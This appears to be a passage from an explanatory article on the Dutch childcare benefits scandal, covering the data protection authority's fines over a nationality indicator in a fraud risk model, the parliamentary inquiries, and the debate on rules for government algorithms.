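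This weakens the AP's argument on subsidiarity, which depends on there being a less harmful way to achieve the *same* purpose. It does not make the indicator acceptable, because the office still had to justify the unequal treatment and never did. The office could also have left nationality out altogether, as it did in the model's last year.

Neither option would have made selection equal, because proxies such as the age of the citizen service number could have had much the same effect as nationality. The AP assessed only the nationality indicator.

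### Was selection itself an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In 2020 the AP concluded that the article did not apply to the model, because a caseworker reviewed every selected claim.

That conclusion became less certain in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if another party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

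The benefits office's caseworkers did not see the risk score, so they did not use it directly when deciding entitlement. But the decision to hold back a payment for review depended largely on the model's ranking, and a parent with a new claim could then go without benefit for months. There is a good case that such a delay significantly affects a family. The AP noted the delays in 2020 but did not consider whether selecting a claim for review was itself a decision.

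If it was, the office would have needed a specific legal basis. The Dutch law implementing the GDPR allows public bodies to take some decisions automatically, and the AP accepted that this covered the routine award of benefits, because the computer applied fixed legal conditions to each person's data. But that exception does not cover decisions based on profiling, and the AP had classified the model as profiling.

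### How the fine reached €2.75 million

In August 2020 the AP told the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the benefits office's data, that it intended to impose a penalty. State secretary Van Huffelen replied on the minister's behalf in September and accepted the facts and the violations. She wrote that the office had added the nationality indicator because of what it had found in earlier checks. The ministry gave different reasons in 2021.

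The AP decided on the fines on 25 November 2021 and announced them on 7 December. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) sets out the calculation. Under the AP's fining policy, the three violations belonged to a category with a standard fine of €525,000 and a maximum of €750,000. The AP raised all three fines to that maximum. It then moved the two discriminatory uses to the next category up and imposed that category's maximum of €1 million for each.

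| Use of nationality | Period counted for the fine | Discriminatory? | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored dual nationalities | January 2016 – June 2020 | No | €750,000 |
| Dutch/non-Dutch indicator | March 2016 – October 2018 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
| Searches for organised fraud | January 2016 – February 2019 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
| **Total** | | | **€2,750,000** |

The AP did not impose separate fines for discrimination because it was already fining the same conduct for being unlawful. Instead, it raised those fines to account for the discrimination.

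The AP gave other reasons for the increases. Nationality is sensitive information, and most parents could not afford childcare without the benefit, so they could hardly refuse to let the office use their data. The violations were systematic and lasted for years. The AP had already advised in 2012 against keeping unnecessary records of dual nationality. It also cited the Tax Administration's incorrect statements of July 2017, which had misled and delayed the investigation, and its late replies in 2019.

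The AP estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. The model selected far fewer people, but it processed the nationality of applicants whether or not it selected them. Between 543,000 and 634,000 households received childcare benefit each year from 2016 to 2018.

The AP also cited the harm to families who had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and wrote that the unnecessary use of nationality had increased the risk of being wrongly labelled a fraudster. It used this argument for all three fines together, but the argument fits the fraud searches best, because the model did not use the stored dual nationalities, and the model's nationality indicator affected who was reviewed, not what the caseworker decided.

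The AP had no power to fine these violations before 1 January 2016, so it counted only conduct from that date. It counted use of the indicator only from March because of the missing documentation. The fine therefore does not cover the model's first years, when nationality probably influenced the scores most.

On the day of the announcement, Van Huffelen apologised again to affected parents and told parliament that the government would not contest the fine. She called it "very painful" and hoped to pay it before the end of the year, according to the letter from the Ministry of Finance. Because the government accepted the findings, it never asked a court to review the AP's reasoning, including the questionable comparison with an indicator based on residence status.

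### The FSV fine and later supervision

On 12 April 2022 the AP announced a larger fine of €3.7 million over FSV, the Tax Administration's register of fraud signals. People sometimes confuse it with the fine for the use of nationality, but it did not concern the risk-classification model.

The Ministerie van Financiën listed the six parts of the FSV fine in a letter to parliament:

| Violation | Fine |
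| --- | --- |
| No legal basis for the register | €1,000,000 |
| No sufficiently specific purpose | €750,000 |
| Inaccurate data | €750,000 |
| Keeping data too long | €250,000 |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Failure to consult the internal privacy officer in time | €450,000 |

The AP treated the earlier violations involving nationality as a reason for a higher fine, and saw a years-long pattern of carelessness. State secretary Marnix van Rij accepted this fine as well.

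The AP has continued to supervise how the Tax Administration selects people for checks. In July 2025 it issued findings on another system, the Risk Analysis Model (RAM). In August it demanded that the Tax Administration test its selection tools, and in February 2026 it assessed the resulting plan.

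## The parliamentary inquiries and the Digital Affairs Committee

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) investigated the scandal in 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. Only the second inquiry examined the risk-classification model. Between the two inquiries, the House's Digital Affairs Committee debated rules for government algorithms and often used the scandal as an example.

### An inquiry that left out the model

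The House set up the 2020 parliamentary inquiry to find out what ministers had known about the harsh treatment of parents, how far they had directed it and why it had lasted so long. The committee had less than six months. It studied public papers, demanded extra documents on a few subjects, and questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath from 16 to 26 November 2020.

The Tweede Kamer committee's report *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) blamed all three branches of the state. Cabinet and parliament had passed a law without a hardship clause. The finance ministry had dealt with parents in groups, cancelled whole claims over small mistakes and wrongly branded parents as deliberate fraudsters. The administrative courts had upheld these practices for years, although the law did not compel them to.

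The committee made no findings about the model. Its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, and it referred readers to the AP's investigation for these. The 2020 inquiry is good evidence about the strict law, the group investigations and the courts, but it cannot support the claim that an algorithm caused the scandal.

Rutte's cabinet replied on 15 January 2021, the day it resigned, and expressed a "deep feeling of shame". According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the reply also covered preventing discrimination and the government's use of nationality data. The House then adopted two motions in the inquiry's file that went further on technology than the inquiry had. Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks asked for a public register of government algorithms, and Lilian Marijnissen of the Socialist Party (SP) asked for a plan to clean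 up tainted data in public bodies. Both motions ended up on the agenda of the Digital Affairs Committee.

### The debate of 22 March 2022

Questions about the model went mostly to the Finance Committee, which had demanded the list of factors in December 2021 and also oversees compensation for parents. The Digital Affairs Committee worked on rules for all public bodies.

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records the committee's first debate with Alexandra van Huffelen in her new post as state secretary for digitalisation. She had previously answered for the benefits office. Renske Leijten, who chaired the meeting and also spoke for the SP, had sat on the 2020 inquiry. Four of the eight members present brought up the scandal in their opening speeches:

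| Member | Point about the scandal | Main demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Baarle (DENK) | The state treated people as a risk because of their descent | A legal duty to design systems so that they do not discriminate; an outside check on ministries' reviews of their own models |
| Bouchallikh (GroenLinks) | Amnesty International had shown that it involved human rights violations | A binding human rights assessment; a national algorithm register |
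| Kathmann (PvdA) | The same groups, often people on low incomes, are hit hardest each time | €100 million for the AP; no real-time self-learning algorithms for far-reaching decisions |
| Leijten (SP) | The government had not learned from it | A halt to profiling until the data were clean and officials had absorbed the human rights assessment |

Members used the scandal as their reference point when they talked about algorithms, but it was much less important to the debate as a whole, which also covered digital identity, login methods and help for people who struggle online. Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 supported the human rights assessment and the register without mentioning the scandal. Rajkowski of the VVD doubted whether a new legal duty would add much, since discrimination was already illegal.

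None of the opening speeches explained how the model had worked. Van Baarle said the government had seen people as a risk because they or their parents came from another country. The nationality indicator gave all Dutch citizens the same value, so it did not record whether they or their parents came from abroad. Leijten's example of people who had received unlawful refusal letters concerned a blacklist, apparently FSV. Kathmann's remark about low incomes came closest to matching the selection records. The members spoke a month before the ministry published its full comparison of selected and other recipients.

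### From demands to rules

Ministries were then reviewing their own risk models for indicators related to descent, and were due to finish in the second quarter of 2022. Van Baarle did not trust them to do this alone. During a recent debate it had emerged that checks on the population register had also been discriminatory, while the ministry responsible was still reviewing its models.

Leijten raised a different problem with the clean-up, saying that officials were proposing to get around the limits on using personal characteristics by selecting on holiday destination, starting with Suriname and Morocco. Whether or not she described the plans fairly, the benefits model carried a similar risk, because deleting nationality from a database would have left in place a close proxy, the age of the citizen service number.

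Amsterdam and Rotterdam already had algorithm registers in 2022. Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted the national register to show which data an algorithm used, whether it led to a decision and what it meant for the people concerned. The government put a national register online in December 2022, at first without a legal duty to publish in it. An entry with that much detail would have revealed to outsiders in 2013 that the benefits office was scoring nationality, which the AP learned only years later, though it would not have explained why the office had selected a particular parent's claim.

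A method for the human rights assessment already existed. Researchers at Utrecht University had written the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials use it to work through questions about an algorithm's purpose, its data, how staff will use it and the rights it may affect. Bouchallikh objected to relying on such guidance. That spring the House adopted her motion with Dekker-Abdulaziz, which asked the government to make an assessment compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A motion puts political pressure on a government but does not itself create a legal duty. IGB-Huur, the model's successor for housing benefit, did get a human rights assessment.

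### What the 2024 inquiry found about the model

The 2024 parliamentary inquiry had a much wider task than the first. It had to explain thirty years of fraud policy in benefits and social security, including the use of risk profiles. The committee demanded internal notes, minutes and emails, held private preliminary interviews and then questioned witnesses in public. It concentrated on the benefits office and the employee insurance agency UWV.

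The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) treats the model as one contributor among many. The model is one of eight case studies in a single chapter, and that chapter supports one of six main conclusions. The others concern badly designed laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, the failure of legal protection, budget pressure and MPs' own part in toughening the policy.

It did uncover a good deal about how the model came about. Staff of the benefits office built it with outside help. In 2012 the office invited three consultancies to present ideas for checking claims earlier, and it chose Deloitte. Management approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. Five days later a television programme broke the story of the Bulgarian fraud, which prompted senior officials to decide on 25 April to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, the weekend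 of King Willem-Alexander's inauguration.

Paul Veringmeier, who led the team responsible, testified that experienced colleagues had drawn up the indicators that weekend. There was no functional design and no data protection assessment. Deloitte had assumed that the assessment was the office's job.

Deloitte also gave the committee an internal presentation from 2016 listing problems with the model. The office was not retraining it regularly, staff did not properly understand the risk scores, and the office was increasingly using the scores in ad hoc checks. Sander Koemans, who had worked on the model at Deloitte, said the office had once gone several months without retraining it. The ministry's 2021 description of a model that regularly learned from new cases therefore overstated how often the office retrained it, at least for part of the period.

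The committee followed the AP in finding that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and had led to unequal treatment. It also concluded that nobody had tested the indicators for validity and reliability or corrected the model for bias. It found that repeated selection of the same groups had created a self-reinforcing loop. As a result, single mothers, people on low incomes and people of non-Dutch descent were checked disproportionately often.

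Some of the committee's conclusions go further than the evidence. The committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the ministry could supply training databases for only two years, 2014 and 2019, and the results of the model's runs were missing. It still concluded that the model "was not effective" at estimating risk. Elsewhere in the same report, it called the model's relevance to fighting fraud unclear, which is more defensible because a model that was not properly validated may still have had some predictive value.

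The loop is plausible given where the training examples came from. The committee gave single parenthood as an example but had no measurements of the loop. According to the ministry, the opposite happened with nationality, which lost weight as an indicator over the years.

### A second selection method, often confused with the model

The committee devoted much of its account to "hot/hor", short for "high benefit, high risk". This was the office's name for its check on everyone applying for more than €20,000 a year in benefits. The Tax Administration had taken the idea from its VAT checks. In childcare benefit, the method mainly selected the poorest applicants, because they receive the most.

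A memo of July 2010 proposed ranking the hot/hor cases with a points system. A foreign nationality would add 10 points, but Nigerian or Dominican nationality would add 30. A "high-risk" postcode would add 10 and single parenthood 5, while having wealth would subtract 50. The committee presented this as an example of a possible model and did not show that the office ever used it. The memo is still disturbing because it proposed scoring particular nationalities three years before the risk-classification model existed.

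The committee sometimes confused the two methods. Its overview of the risk-classification model lists postcode as an indicator, but according to the ministry's 2022 analysis, the model had no indicator for where people lived. The postcode may have come from the 2010 proposal. The committee also labelled the November 2019 figures on the model's 1,000 highest scores as hot/hor figures. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the AP, gave confusing testimony that second nationality "was and was not" used in the model, before explaining that the distinction was between Dutch and non-Dutch.

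The finding that the office shared risk scores outside the Tax Administration is also uncertain, since PwC had found no sign of this. According to the committee's own evidence, the office did not pass on the scores in the joint address checks. It gave the other bodies a reason for selecting an address, such as "risk childcare benefit", so they could learn that someone had been flagged but not see the score. A labour inspectorate memo from January 2018 recorded an agreement to add two indicators based on the office's scores to SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to detect possible fraud. The committee did not establish that the indicators were added.

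### Did officials use nationality deliberately?

MPs sent the committee this question in writing after the report came out. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the committee answered in April 2024 that it could not settle the matter because it had not investigated the intentions of those involved.

The answer shows that staff chose to supply the software with nationality data and kept it in after the deputy ombudsman had questioned it. It is still unknown whether they wanted to single out foreigners, believed that foreigners needed help with the forms, or gave it little thought during a rushed weekend. The AP's finding of discrimination did not depend on their motive.

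### What the committee wanted and what the government accepted

The committee wrote that risk selection can work well with the right safeguards, and it did not ask for a ban. It said public bodies should use risk selection sparingly, always check some people at random, and be able to explain why each indicator is suitable and necessary. It also said people should be able to defend themselves against a decision that a risk model contributed to. The committee wanted at least €100 million a year for the AP, the amount Kathmann had asked for in 2022, and wanted equal treatment law to cover government acts such as checks on benefits.

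In June 2024 the outgoing cabinet sent a letter leaving the substantive reply to its successor (Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024). The new cabinet replied on 5 December, in a second Tweede Kamer document with the same title (2024). It wanted to keep risk selection, and it listed four safeguards: research behind each model, regular monitoring and evaluation, advice from ethics committees, and random checks at the benefits office and the social security agencies. It set no minimum share for the random checks.

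The cabinet did not adopt the AP's figure of €100 million. The authority would have about €49 million in 2025, and the cabinet thought that work inside public bodies to prevent violations might achieve more than additional supervision.

It promised further study of equal treatment law. It also pointed out that courts can already review discrimination by the state and that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights can judge complaints about race in social security. This corrects the committee's statement that people had nowhere to go. However, a complaint about the model's nationality indicator would not obviously fit the existing rule on race, because the AP established discrimination by nationality but did not establish racial discrimination.

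A separate state commission on discrimination and racism was to advise by 1 May 2026 on whether the law should ban using ethnicity to fight fraud, and whether it should require public bodies to report regularly on how they prevent discrimination.

### Stricter limits or better safeguards?

The case for binding limits rests largely on how the benefits office behaved when it had a choice. Under political pressure, it launched the model in a weekend, skipped the privacy assessment and kept the nationality indicator after a warning. Guidance is easiest to ignore in such circumstances. A compulsory assessment would at least have made somebody write down why nationality was in the model, which the ministry can no longer find out. Kathmann added the legal argument that a public body must give proper reasons for its decisions, which it cannot do if nobody understands what the algorithm did.

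Rajkowski's doubt is a serious objection to this. The nationality indicator was already unlawful under the privacy law in force, and the AP needed three years from the first tip to its report. That suggests enforcement was at least as weak as the rules. But it also counts against the cabinet's reply, in which the cabinet declined to give the AP the money the inquiry had recommended.

The cabinet's strongest argument for keeping risk selection is the scale of the benefits system. In 2023, 5.9 million households received about €19 billion in benefits, and caseworkers can check only a small part of these payments. If they checked entirely at random, they would spend most of their time on correct claims and miss more overpayments, which parents would later have to repay. Leijten's halt to profiling would also have raised the question of what should replace it. Hot/hor used a €20,000 threshold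 rather than self-learning software, and it too affected mainly people with low incomes.

The inquiry and the cabinet agree on random checks as a safeguard. These would show whether the model found more wrong claims than chance, which the benefits office could never establish. Testing for discrimination is harder. Van Weerdenburg of the PVV pointed out in the 2022 debate that if public bodies stop recording characteristics such as descent, they can no longer check whether a system treats groups differently. Van Baarle replied that the use of such data should depend on the purpose, so that the state could use them to promote equal representation but never to select people for checks. That distinction would permit a bias test, provided that the people who select claims cannot access the data.
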